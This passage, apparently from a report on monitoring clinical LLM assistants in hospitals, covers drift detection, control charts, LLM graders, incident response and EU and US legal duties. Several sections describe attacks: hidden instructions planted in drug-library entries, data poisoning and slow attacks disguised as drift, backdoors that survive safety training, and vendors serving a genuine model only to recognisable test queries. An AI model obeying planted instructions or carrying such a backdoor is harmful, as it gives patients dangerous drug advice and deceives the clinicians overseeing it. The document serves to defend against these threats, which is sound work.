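Many hospitals could not run this test. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway returned the probabilities, and a hospital that buys an assistant from its record vendor may have no direct access to the model. A vendor could also recognise a one-letter request as a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could use the genuine model for recognisable test queries and a substitute for ordinary ones, so test questions should resemble normal use.

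Correctly detecting a change in the model does not show whether its medical answers got better or worse, but it gives staff a reason to rerun their fixed test cases. Finding no change does not prove that the model is safe, since a model that already had a backdoor when it was deployed would look stable.

### Rerunning fixed cases

The hospital keeps a private set of cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on. It runs them after every known or suspected change, and also on a schedule in case it missed one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running LLM systems safely, gives a simple measure of how much an update changed:

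D = fixed cases whose outcome differs between versions ÷ all fixed cases

The outcome is the type of response, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the question to a person. Suppose 24 of 300 cases change, so D is 8%. Clinicians read those 24 and judge that 18 got worse and six got better. If changes were equally likely to be better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the update probably did harm. Staff should also run the old version twice, while it is still available, to see how many outcomes change without any update.

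D misses changes in the content of answers. If both versions answer the warfarin question but only the old one warns of bleeding, D shows no change. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring correctness and testing each update on new cases as well as the fixed ones.

Stanford Medicine reruns fixed test cases for ChatEHR, an LLM system connected to its patient records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven automated tasks, one of which looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. For each new task, staff assemble a set of patients, the relevant part of each record, the prompt and the correct answers. They rerun the set whenever a model is updated or withdrawn, and use the scores to decide whether to switch models. They also add cases from clinicians' feedback. This keeps the set relevant, but it means scores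 aren't comparable from year to year, so it would be sensible to report scores on the original cases separately.

A fixed test can also stop a bad update before release. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* that Canvas Medical, which makes medical-record software, tested seven versions of its Hyperscribe agent this way, and that the median score rose from 84% to 95%. Several of these researchers work for the company, and repeated tuning to one scoring scheme may have inflated the scores.

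Some fixed tests have no right answers. In *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) had ChatGPT 5.4 make a fixed series of two-way choices to record how it frames sensitive topics. If those choices later shifted, staff would review how the model speaks to patients. Harada recorded only a baseline, on one day in March 2026, so nobody yet knows how well the method detects a real change.

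Because the cases stay the same, this layer misses problems with new kinds of patients or questions. Finding those requires looking at live use.

### Tracking inputs and outputs

Software can check every live question without a clinician's help. Guan and colleagues define a change in inputs as

difference between reference inputs and current inputs > limit

and a fall in performance as

current score < baseline score − tolerated fall

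Checking whether the inputs have changed requires no correct answers, so it is much easier than checking whether performance has fallen, and people are tempted to use it as a substitute. Dolin and colleagues argue for keeping the two tests separate. Inputs and performance can change independently. If a hospital opens a ward for older patients, its charts will get longer, but the assistant may summarise them just as well. The assistant's answers may also become wrong when a guideline changes, even if doctors keep asking the same questions.

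Another difficulty at large hospitals is that trivial changes become statistically significant. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 questions a week, and the share about patients over 65 rises from 50% to 52%. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time, but it is unlikely to affect anyone's care. An input alarm is therefore a reason to grade more answers from the affected group, but not evidence that those answers are worse.

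Staff can track inputs such as chart length, patients' languages and the share of charts without a medication list. They can also track outputs, including refusals, response times, answers without citations and how often the assistant mentions drug interactions. A sudden drop in interaction warnings might reveal within a day that the search component no longer recognises warfarin's code. It might also mean that doctors asked fewer questions about drugs that day.

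Stanford has a good way to isolate faults in the data. Staff periodically re-extract the records of some patients in the fixed set and compare them with the stored copies. The two should match, so a difference points to a failure in retrieval or a change in how the hospital documents care. This check does not test whether the model uses the data correctly.

### Grading a random sample of live work

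Clinicians have to grade a sample of the system's real answers to show how often those answers are wrong. Staff should draw the sample at random from everything the system produces, because complaints are too few and too selective. At Stanford, about 5% of users give feedback, and a third of that feedback is negative.

Users may also stop reporting problems as a tool becomes routine. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Belgian university hospital. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it. More than a thousand people used it after the hospital-wide launch, yet total feedback fell.

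Feedback can miss errors in which the software fails to flag a suitable patient. Stanford's clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of the hospice task's results, meaning they agreed that a flagged patient might be suitable. They were not asked about patients the software had not flagged, so the 81% might not change even if the software began to miss half of the suitable patients. A random sample therefore has to include unflagged patients.

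For its chat tool, Stanford sampled 10% of conversations from September to December 2025, which included 719 summaries. The method breaks each summary into individual claims and looks for support for each one in the patient's record. Shah and colleagues report an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, compared with 2.49 in 447 summaries from the July pilot. This difference is not good evidence of improvement, because it could easily be chance even if the counts varied only as much as purely random events would, and real summaries vary more than that. Like the knowledge-graph screen, the method would pass a summary that left out a penicillin allergy.

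What reviewers grade can change their conclusion. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinicians used an LLM for advice in 2024. The model's guidance on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewing physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. A hospital that graded only agreement with guidelines would have concluded that almost nothing was wrong. Harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes in 67 of the 115 affected cases, so reviewers should also check what the clinician did with the advice.

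Hospitals have to choose among many possible performance measures. At the University of California, San Francisco, a panel rated each one and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility, according to the university's *IMPACC Monitoring*. These cutoffs exclude measures that nobody can collect, but they could also exclude an important one, such as missed diagnoses, because the data are hard to collect.

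### Setting alarm limits

Weekly results vary by chance, so before seeing them the hospital should set a rule for when to act. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Stanford's approach, advises deciding in advance who reviews each measure, when, and what they will do if it changes.

#### Control charts

A control chart plots each week's result against limits based on normal variation. If p is the usual share of acceptable answers and n is the number graded each week, then:

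standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

lower limit = p − 3 × standard error

Suppose clinicians grade 400 answers a week and normally find 90% acceptable. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) = 1.5 percentage points, so an alarm set three standard errors below normal has a threshold of 90 − 4.5 = 85.5%. False alarms should occur about once a decade.

But real declines can go unnoticed. If the true rate falls to 86%, four more patients in every hundred get an unacceptable answer, but the weekly result drops below 85.5% and sets off the alarm in only about 39% of weeks. The hospital would have a 14% chance of seeing no alarm in the first four weeks. If the rate falls to 88%, the alarm goes off in about 6% of weeks.

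The limit depends on an accurate baseline. If the hospital estimates 90% from one week of 400 answers, the true rate could easily be 88.5%, and the chart would then give a false alarm about every 33 weeks. Ten weeks of grading before launch would give a much more precise estimate. The formula also assumes that answers are independent, and 400 answers to the same few doctors provide less information than 400 independent ones.

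#### Adding up small falls

A control chart judges each week alone and ignores the fact that last week was also slightly bad. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page described in 1954, adds the shortfalls together. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying it for tracking vendors' models. For the same 400 answers a week, one reasonable version is:

S this week = the larger of 0 and (S last week + 89.25 − this week's percentage)

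The alarm sounds when S passes 7.5, which is five standard errors. S tends to fall back towards zero in ordinary weeks because 89.25 is half a standard error below the baseline. If every week's result were 88%, S would grow by 1.25 a week and pass the limit in the seventh week.

| True share of acceptable answers | Weeks in which the control chart trips | Average wait, control chart | Average wait, CUSUM |
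|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no fall) | Under 0.2% | More than 10 years | More than 10 years |
| 88% | 6% | 16 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 86% | 39% | 2.6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 84% | 79% | 1.3 weeks | 2 weeks |

The control chart detects large falls slightly faster, and the CUSUM detects small ones much faster. Both use the same grades, so a hospital can run them together with almost no extra work, though it will get slightly more false alarms.

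#### Rare, severe errors

Neither chart helps much with detecting rare but dangerous errors. If one answer in 1,000 contains a severe error, a weekly sample of 400 will include at least one in only about 33% of weeks (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). If the error rate doubles, that rises to 55% of weeks, and it would take months to distinguish the two rates. At the original rate, clinicians would have to grade about 3,000 answers, or seven and a half weeks' worth, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one severe error.

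At a rate of one severe error per 1,000 answers, an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a week would make ten severe errors a week. A hospital should check high-risk answers separately, for example by screening them against its pharmacists' interaction database. It should investigate every severe error it finds, without waiting for a monitoring chart to reach its alert threshold.

### Combining a few human grades with many automated ones

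If a clinician needs five minutes to grade an answer, 400 answers take 33 hours a week. An automated grader can cover far more, but it makes mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human grades to correct the automated ones:

estimated error rate = w × grader's rate on ungraded answers + (clinicians' rate on a small sample − w × grader's rate on the same sample)

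Here "ungraded" means that no clinician has graded the answer, and w sets how much to rely on the automated grader. Suppose w is 1 and the grader marks 12% of 1,500 answers as wrong. On another 100 answers, clinicians find 10% wrong and the grader finds 7%. The grader is missing some errors, so the estimate is 12 + (10 − 7) = 15%. The correction works even with a poor grader, though the estimate is less precise. The clinicians must grade a random sample. If they grade only answers that somebody complained about, the correction will be wrong.

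The method averages these estimates from the start of monitoring and puts a margin of error around the result. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on average error rate since launch > upper bound on baseline error rate + tolerated rise

Staff can check this rule as often as they like, because the bounds keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level chosen in advance. Zhang and colleagues usually set that level at 25%, which a hospital might find too high.

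In the LLM test, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several collections, including two medical ones. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 with automated labels. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 when it used only the true labels.

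The automated labels therefore cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220, a useful but modest reduction of 12%. At 16 answers per step, the model still gave about 3,500 answers between crossing the limit and the alarm. The timing of the alarm also depended on the quality of the grader. With GPT-4.1, the alarm came at step 461, or 450 when the method adjusted w as it ran. With the weakest grader and a fixed w, it came at step 528, hardly better than with no grader.

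Much of the remaining delay comes from averaging over the whole period since launch. Suppose an assistant has had a 10% error rate for a year, the hospital tolerates 12%, and the rate suddenly jumps to 16%. The average since launch won't reach 12% for another 26 weeks, even if clinicians grade every answer perfectly. A hospital could restart the average every month or two, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. A CUSUM is a better choice for detecting sudden changes.

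Zhang and colleagues obtained similar results with a compressed version of MedGemma, a medical model. The change in that test, though, was a growing share of non-medical questions, which is a much less subtle problem than an assistant starting to miss drug interactions.

### Using LLMs as monitors

The value of automated grading depends on where the grader makes mistakes. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* reports that LLMs closely reproduced clinicians' ratings of discharge summaries but did worse on the section about medication changes. Clinicians should keep grading that section themselves, along with other material where errors could cause serious harm.

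One possible remedy is to take a vote among several models. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*. They tested a commercial tool, not itself an LLM, that looks for bleeding in brain scans so that radiologists can read urgent cases first. Nine LLMs read the conclusions of radiologists' reports on 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals and recorded whether each described a bleed. The researchers then compared the tool's results with the LLMs' combined answers.

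Flanders and colleagues measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The tool scored 0.571 against the vote of all nine models and 0.522 against GPT-4o alone. They conclude that a group of models is a more reliable monitor than one, but the tool's closer agreement with the group doesn't establish that the group's verdicts are more accurate. The figures do show that switching graders can make an unchanged tool appear to improve or decline. A hospital that replaces its grader should run the old and new ones side by side for a while.

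The comparison with human readers is more informative. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the tool and the LLMs disagreed, and excluded 236 that were too vague or incomplete to classify. On the rest, a single model, Llama-3.3 70B, performed best, correctly classifying 85% of the reports that described a bleed and 72% of those that did not. Those figures would probably be higher on ordinary reports, since the disputed ones are harder to classify.

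Voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the models share. The LLMs often counted swelling or bruising of the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, apparently because the prompt did not explain the difference. The radiologists had also seen the tool's result before writing their reports, so some of its errors may have influenced the reports that the LLMs used to check it.

A similar project checked software that detects blood clots in the lungs. *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, a summary on the website of the imaging company Aidoc, describes 11,999 scans. The software and an LLM reading the report disagreed on 373 of them (3.1%). The researchers defined drift as a disagreement rate outside its 95% range for seven days in a row. That rule should produce very few false alarms, but it may miss real problems. The hospital averaged about 26 scans and less than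 one disagreement a day. If the researchers calculated the rate daily, it would rarely stay above the range for seven days in a row, even if disagreements tripled.

Another approach measures how certain a tool is about each scan. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) says that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust monitoring, and proposes using a group of models to measure a tool's certainty about brain bleeds. This approach can warn a radiologist immediately, without waiting for a report, but it doesn't replace checking results.

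### Pooling errors by capability

A hospital may use one model for dozens of tasks and have few graded answers for each. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping tasks that rely on the same capability, such as summarising or translating, and counting their errors together. They imagine a hospital that uses an LLM to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally omits something in each task, but too rarely to raise an alarm. When staff count the omissions together, they see a clear pattern and trace it to very long inputs, and one fix then helps all three tasks.

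Pooling results across tasks can help when a fault affects all of them. Suppose clinicians grade 150 answers a week for each of three tasks, 4% of answers normally have an omission, and a fault doubles that rate to 8% in every task. With three-standard-error limits, a pooled chart would signal in 83% of weeks. Staff watching three separate charts would see at least one signal in about two-thirds of weeks, although each chart alone would signal in only about a third. Comparing the pooled chart with a single task's chart would therefore overstate the benefit of pooling.

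If the fault affects only one task, pooling makes detection worse. The pooled chart raises an alarm in about 9% of weeks, while that task's own chart does so in a third, because the two healthy tasks dilute the signal. A hospital that adopts pooling should therefore keep separate charts for its riskiest tasks. Kellogg and colleagues also expect very high-risk uses to still need their own monitoring.

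The proposal has no field data behind it, and Kellogg and colleagues leave open how often to test and what error rate should trigger an alarm. Their list of capabilities is unfinished, and many of the measures still depend on human review. Most importantly, nobody has shown that tasks with the same label tend to fail together. Summarising a long hospital stay and writing simple instructions for a patient may both be labelled summarising, but an omission that is a mistake in the first may be deliberate in the second.

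Hospitals could test the idea with grades they already have. They would apply separate and pooled charts to the same weeks, chosen to include past faults with known causes, and compare how soon each would have raised an alarm and how many false alarms it would have given. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest that institutions using the same model share their monitoring results, which would not require sharing patient data. The combined results would include more faults and might show whether a problem lies in the model or in one hospital's prompts and records.

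## Responding to an alarm and meeting legal duties

An alarm means the model's answers have probably got worse, but staff don't yet know why or which patients were affected. They have to act before they find the cause, and in the right order, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence.

### The order of response

The first priority after an alarm is to find patients who may have been harmed. If the assistant may have missed interactions with warfarin, a pharmacist can search the pharmacy system, without relying on the assistant's logs, for everyone who recently received warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. The search should cover a period starting well before the alarm, because a small decline can take weeks to show up on a monitoring chart.

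Staff then restrict the tool or withdraw it. If the errors are confined to drug questions, they can block those questions and leave record searches running. If nobody knows how far the problem extends, switching the tool off is safer. If the tool can change records or prepare orders, staff should revoke those permissions immediately. Doctors who lose access may turn to a consumer chatbot, so the hospital should tell them what to use in the meantime, such as its drug-interaction database or a pharmacist's phone line.

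Next, before anyone repairs anything, staff should copy the questions, the passages the model received, its answers, the system prompt, the search settings and the document library, and ask the vendor to keep its own records. Restoring last week's copy of the library first might erase the altered entry and the record of who edited it.

They should look for the cause only after that, then restore a version known to work and retest it. They should not quietly replace a model that fails a security check. Goh and colleagues advise escalating such a failure because it may indicate a sophisticated attack. Reporting usually comes last, but legal deadlines can start on the day somebody learns of the harm, so someone on staff should check them on the first day.

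### Two updates in one week

Suppose the publisher of the drug library sends revised entries on Monday, and the vendor replaces the model on Thursday. The following week, clinicians find many more wrong answers about drugs. The hospital has 200 drug questions in its fixed test set, so staff run them with every combination of old and new. These are invented results:

| | Old library | New library |
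|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8 wrong (4%) | 12 wrong (6%) |
| New model | 10 wrong (5%) | 36 wrong (18%) |

Each update alone added one or two percentage points to the error rate, which could be chance. If the two effects added up, the error rate with both updates would be about 7% (4 + 2 + 1). It is 18%, so most of the increase comes from combining the updates.

Testing only some of the combinations would have misled the investigators. If they had restored only the old library, errors would have fallen from 18% to 5%, and they would have blamed the publisher. Restoring only the old model would have cut errors from 18% to 6% and led them to blame the vendor.

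A false entry that misled both models would instead raise both models' error rates with the new library. A worse model would make more errors with either library. If all four rates were near 4%, the fault would probably be in something the fixed questions don't cover, such as the medication lists from the pharmacy system.

If the vendor has already withdrawn the old model, the hospital can grade the answers it logged between Monday and Thursday, when the old model was using the new library. The comparison is rougher because those answers are to different questions from the ones in the fixed set.

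The table doesn't show whether anyone did this deliberately. Perhaps the publisher moved the interaction warnings to the end of each entry, where the software splits them into separate passages that the search often misses. The old model might have flagged the gap and advised the doctor to check, while the new one answers anyway. The same four numbers could also appear if somebody had hidden an instruction in a revised entry and only the new model followed it.

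To tell these apart, staff have to read the exact text the model received, including anything invisible on screen, and rerun the failed questions with suspicious passages removed. They should also compare the hospital's copy of each entry with the publisher's. A false claim that appears only in the hospital's copy suggests a local edit, and the log may show whose account made it. If the publisher's copy also contains the claim, the error or attack happened before the entry reached the hospital.

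They should also run both models with the library disconnected, to see whether only the new one gives the wrong drug advice. Goh and colleagues warn that staff can mistake a fault planted before deployment for an attack on the running system.

Comparing the model with other vendors' models may help explain an alarm. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that if several different models agree with each other but differ from earlier versions, the cause is probably a legitimate change, such as new medical knowledge. If one vendor's model differs from the rest, they would suspect that model. This is a reasonable start, but a model would also differ from the rest if its vendor were the first to adopt a new guideline.

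### When a slow attack looks like drift

A sudden change gives investigators a date to work from, but an attacker who makes many small changes can keep each one within normal variation. If the hospital regularly recalculates its baseline from recent results, the baseline will shift with the attack.

Ordinary software already shifts medical records in ways that could hide an attack that pushes them in the same direction. *Adversarial Ontology* cites estimates that AI documentation tools raise recorded symptom levels by 30% to 51%, and that coding assistants raise the billing levels of visits by 8 to 13 percentage points.

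*Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026) simulated slow and sudden attacks on a primary care practice with 1,000 synthetic patients and five linked AI tools for scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times. In the slow attack, they introduced a 1% distortion over 100 feedback cycles, in which the tools' output affected their later input. Total error reached 2.94, compared with 0.31 from accidental drift. A single 10% distortion without feedback produced a total error of 0.39, which the researchers consider indistinguishable from noise in practice.

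This comparison doesn't show that slowness itself makes an attack more harmful. If the slow attack added 1% in every cycle, its distortions would total 100%, or 170% if they compounded (1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70). Either total is at least ten times the single 10% distortion, and the slow attack also had feedback. A fairer test would spread the same 10% over 100 cycles and turn on feedback in both scenarios. A hospital would also want to know how many cycles pass before an alarm, since an error more than nine times the baseline should eventually trigger one.

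The simulation also gives reason to doubt that strong amplification is a sign of an attack. An earlier paper on the same simulated practice, *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026), defines an amplification factor that equals 1 when the tools' errors only add up. Values above 1.2 count as clinically relevant. The five tools had a factor of 1.009 without feedback and 2.245 when referrals fed back into scheduling, with no attacker involved. The later paper describes the slow attack as the only configuration to pass 1.2, which is hard to reconcile with that result unless it refers only to the attack scenarios.

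Running a simulation 100 times reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a wrong assumption. The researchers chose how strongly one tool's errors would affect the next, but in a real practice a receptionist might catch an error by noticing a strange referral and phoning the doctor. The error score also doesn't measure how many patients would be harmed. In another scenario, poisoned data led a tool to rate 11.7% of patients as less urgent than it should have, but that figure means little without the rate for an unpoisoned tool.

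A follow-up, *The Ontological Attack Surface* (2026), examined real records from 275 hospital admissions and found that 31.2% of code assignments were unspecified. This suggests that real records contain the kind of distortion an attacker could exploit, but it isn't evidence of an attack. The analysis also found a false-positive rate of at least 25.8% however the researchers scored the records, which would be far too high for a routine alarm.

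### Privacy rules and divided records

Finding a slow attack may require comparing many patients' records. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a group that recruits 200 to 500 people to attend appointments with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months. AI note-taking tools record the visits accurately, and the hospital later trains its models on the notes. Fraud checks find nothing because the visits took place and the bills are correct.

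US and European privacy laws (HIPAA and the GDPR) allow some analysis of data across patients for healthcare operations and security. Abtahi and colleagues argue that many hospitals still avoid it because they fear breaking the law, and that anti-discrimination law makes it harder to single out suspicious patients. They call these problems substantial but not insurmountable. They know of no precedent for the scripted-patient attack and have low confidence in the scenario.

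Their paper combines laboratory results with projections, which deserve different weight:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a model, with success rates typically of 60% or more | Laboratory experiments, many of them on non-medical data |
| Biased drug recommendations could go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months | Expert estimate for a hypothetical attack |
| A poisoned vendor model could go unnoticed for more than a year | Expert estimate for a hypothetical attack |
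| Poisoned organ-allocation software could go unnoticed for 3 to 5 years | Expert estimate, with low confidence |
| Privacy rules delay detection | Interpretation of the law, with no measured delay |

The paper's methods discussion makes clear that the 6-to-12-month delay comes from expert judgement. This is easy to miss because one summary in the paper puts the delay in the same sentence as its "empirical" findings.

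Splitting records among hospitals can make poisoning hard to detect, even where privacy law poses no obstacle. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same poisoned model, and each normally averages three serious drug errors a month. The poisoning raises that average to four. Even without poisoning, a hospital would see four or more errors in about 35% of months, so it would have little reason to investigate. Across all 100 hospitals, the expected monthly total would rise from 300 to 400, an increase that chance would almost never produce. The hospitals could detect this increase by sharing monthly counts.

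### Why repairs fail

Retraining a model from scratch without the false material is the most thorough repair, but usually only the developer can do it, and only after finding all of that material. Further training on clean data costs less but is less dependable. Goh and colleagues cite research from Anthropic in which backdoors survived the three main methods for making models safer: fine-tuning on good examples, training on human feedback, and training against attacks. Even when retraining corrects a false fact, the model may keep making decisions as if the false fact were true.

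Removing a false document is quicker, but staff also have to remove it from the search index, clear any stored answers, and then look for copies elsewhere. If doctors have pasted "no interaction" into their notes, the assistant may keep finding the claim in patients' charts after the original is gone. Deleting an entire drug entry can cause a different error, because the model then has to answer from its training data, which may be out of date.

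Returning to an earlier model is often the fastest option, if the vendor still offers it. But the earlier model may contain the same backdoor or be easier to attack in other ways. Restoring an old library could also bring back a dose that a guideline has since changed.

Slow attacks make it hard to choose which version to restore. If Abtahi and colleagues' estimate of 6 to 12 months is roughly right, a hospital that keeps three months of backups might have no clean copy. Staff can run the fixed cases on every copy they have, but they should compare the oldest with the newest as well as each copy with the next, because the change from one copy to the next may be too small to see.

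After any repair, staff should rerun the failed questions several times, along with reworded versions of them, treatment decisions that depend on the same fact, and cases on unrelated subjects. The hospital can then reopen the tool to a few users and grade more of its answers than usual.

### Duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

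These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date can continue under the old rules until their design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change.

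The requirements for medical devices may also change before 2028. The Commission can limit Article 15 where device law gives equal protection, and has until August 2027 to specify where. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed amending the list of product laws in Annex I. If medical devices moved to Section B of that list, as machinery has, Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly.

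Developers also lack most of the technical standards they would use to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

### Duties in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has non-binding guidance for AI medical devices. Its January 2025 draft on device lifecycles recommends planning for performance monitoring and includes data poisoning among the security threats to consider. Separate guidance covers "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

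The FDA has so far mainly asked questions about real-world performance. In September 2025, it requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including generative ones, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper from August 2026, covers risk, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. According to the law firm Katten, the paper raises the idea of monitoring the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. This would help with the two-update problem, since a manufacturer may not control when its supplier changes the model.

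For now, this guidance has little effect on clinical LLMs because, according to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

### Which clinical LLMs fall outside device rules

In the US, software for administrative work generally falls outside the medical device rules. So does decision support for clinicians, if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for the exemption for decision support, but a general-purpose chatbot may still fall outside the rules if its developer doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment.

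The warfarin assistant might therefore be exempt because it cites its sources. Retrieval poisoning weakens the reasoning for that exemption, since a doctor who checks the source will find the same false entry.

European law could treat the same assistant differently. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions can be a medical device, even though it doesn't act on the body. A tool that only stores records or drafts letters would usually fall outside the device rules.

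### Reporting an incident

If a regulated device may have caused or contributed to a death, a US hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. The same deadline applies to serious injuries, which the hospital must report to the manufacturer. Manufacturers generally have 30 calendar days to report, or five working days if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. In the EU, manufacturers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health.

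These deadlines depend on harm or the risk of harm, whether or not there was an attack. A US hospital that removes a planted document before it injures anyone generally has no duty to report it under the device rules. If the assistant isn't a device, those rules don't require a report even after an injury, though other safety or privacy laws may. The hospital should still tell the vendor, because other customers may have the same document.

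### Does any rule require adversarial testing?

Abtahi and colleagues found no specific requirement for adversarial testing of AI medical devices in FDA guidance, the AI Act or the EU's medical device regulation. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest. It doesn't prescribe a test, but without testing, a developer would struggle to show that its measures against poisoning work.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has explicitly required developers to carry out adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk. This requirement concerns large-scale risks, so a developer could meet it without testing the model's advice on warfarin.

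Hospitals therefore have to ask for most of this protection in their contracts. A useful contract would require the vendor to give notice before each update, keep the previous version available for several weeks, preserve logs after an incident, and share the results of attack tests on the exact version the hospital will use.

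## What stress tests can and cannot establish

A hospital can cite a test result in support of four quite different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant can fail in a particular way | A failure that testers can reproduce, with a matched control |
| It fails at a stated rate under stated conditions | Many independent cases that resemble those conditions |
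| One version or defence is better than another | Results for both on the same cases, with a gap too large to be chance |
| The assistant is safe to use in patient care | Evidence from real use, as well as attack tests |

Vendors, journalists and sometimes researchers cite evidence for one claim as if it supported a stronger one.

### Showing that a failure can happen

In the thalidomide test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 gave the unsafe answer in all five attacked conversations and none of the five controls. If the hidden instruction had made no difference, the chance of all five unsafe answers occurring in the attacked conversations would have been 1 in 252. Ten conversations are therefore enough to show that the attack can work on that version of GPT-5. A hospital doesn't need to know how often it works before asking the vendor for a defence.

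A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. If GPT-5 had answered safely all five times, a sixth attempt, a different wording or an instruction in an imported letter might still have produced the unsafe answer.

### From a count to a rate

Five successes in five attempts is a rate of 100%, but the true rate could be much lower. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the rate at which five successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

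p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.48

The interval runs from about 48% to 100%. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which gave the unsafe answer in four of five conversations, it runs from 28% to over 99%. The test can't show which of the two models is more resistant.

Similar reasoning applies when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a hospital runs 300 independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce 300 clean results 5% of the time:

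(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

When no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 100 bad answers a week from an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a week. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests, more than most hospitals could ask clinicians to grade.

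#### Repeats are not new cases

These calculations assume that each test provides fresh information, which repeats of one scenario mostly don't. Statisticians adjust for this with the intraclass correlation, r, which is 0 if results from the same case are no more alike than results from different cases, and 1 if they are always identical:

effective number of cases = total tests ÷ (1 + (tests per case − 1) × r)

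*First, do NOHARM* (2025) gives a rare measurement of the correlation r for medical questions. Its NOHARM benchmark has 100 cases, each in an original version and ten variants that shouldn't change the specialist's advice. The correlation was between 0.5 and 0.85, so the 1,100 tests are equivalent to only about 116 to 183 independent ones. If a hospital's 300 tests without a failure consisted of 30 scenarios run ten times each, the same correlation would make them equivalent to 35 to 55 independent tests, and the highest plausible failure rate would rise from 1% to between 5% and 8%.

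A large number of scores can hide a narrow choice of questions, which more scoring can't fix. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a system in which several models grade medical answers for harm, reports 99,715 scoring operations on 2,849 answers, or about 35 per answer.

Lee and colleagues' 108 attacked conversations came from 12 scenarios, ten of which involved red ginseng or oxycodone, so they are strong evidence about those scenarios but weak evidence about blood thinners. The interval of 48% to 100% applies only to further runs of the thalidomide conversation.

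#### Rare triggers

Random testing is especially poor at finding backdoors. Suppose one random prompt in a million contains the trigger. The chance of meeting it at least once in 10,000 tests is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If one question in a million contains the trigger by chance, the hospital would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. In ordinary use, at 10,000 questions a week, somebody would type the trigger by accident about once every two years. But an attacker who can write in a patient's chart could insert it at any time, so the one-in-a-million rate can't be used to predict how often the backdoor will harm someone.

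A model could pass every ordinary test and still have a working backdoor. Ruling one out takes other evidence, such as records of the model's origin or a scan of its weights. But scans can miss backdoors too, and Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 models that had one kind.
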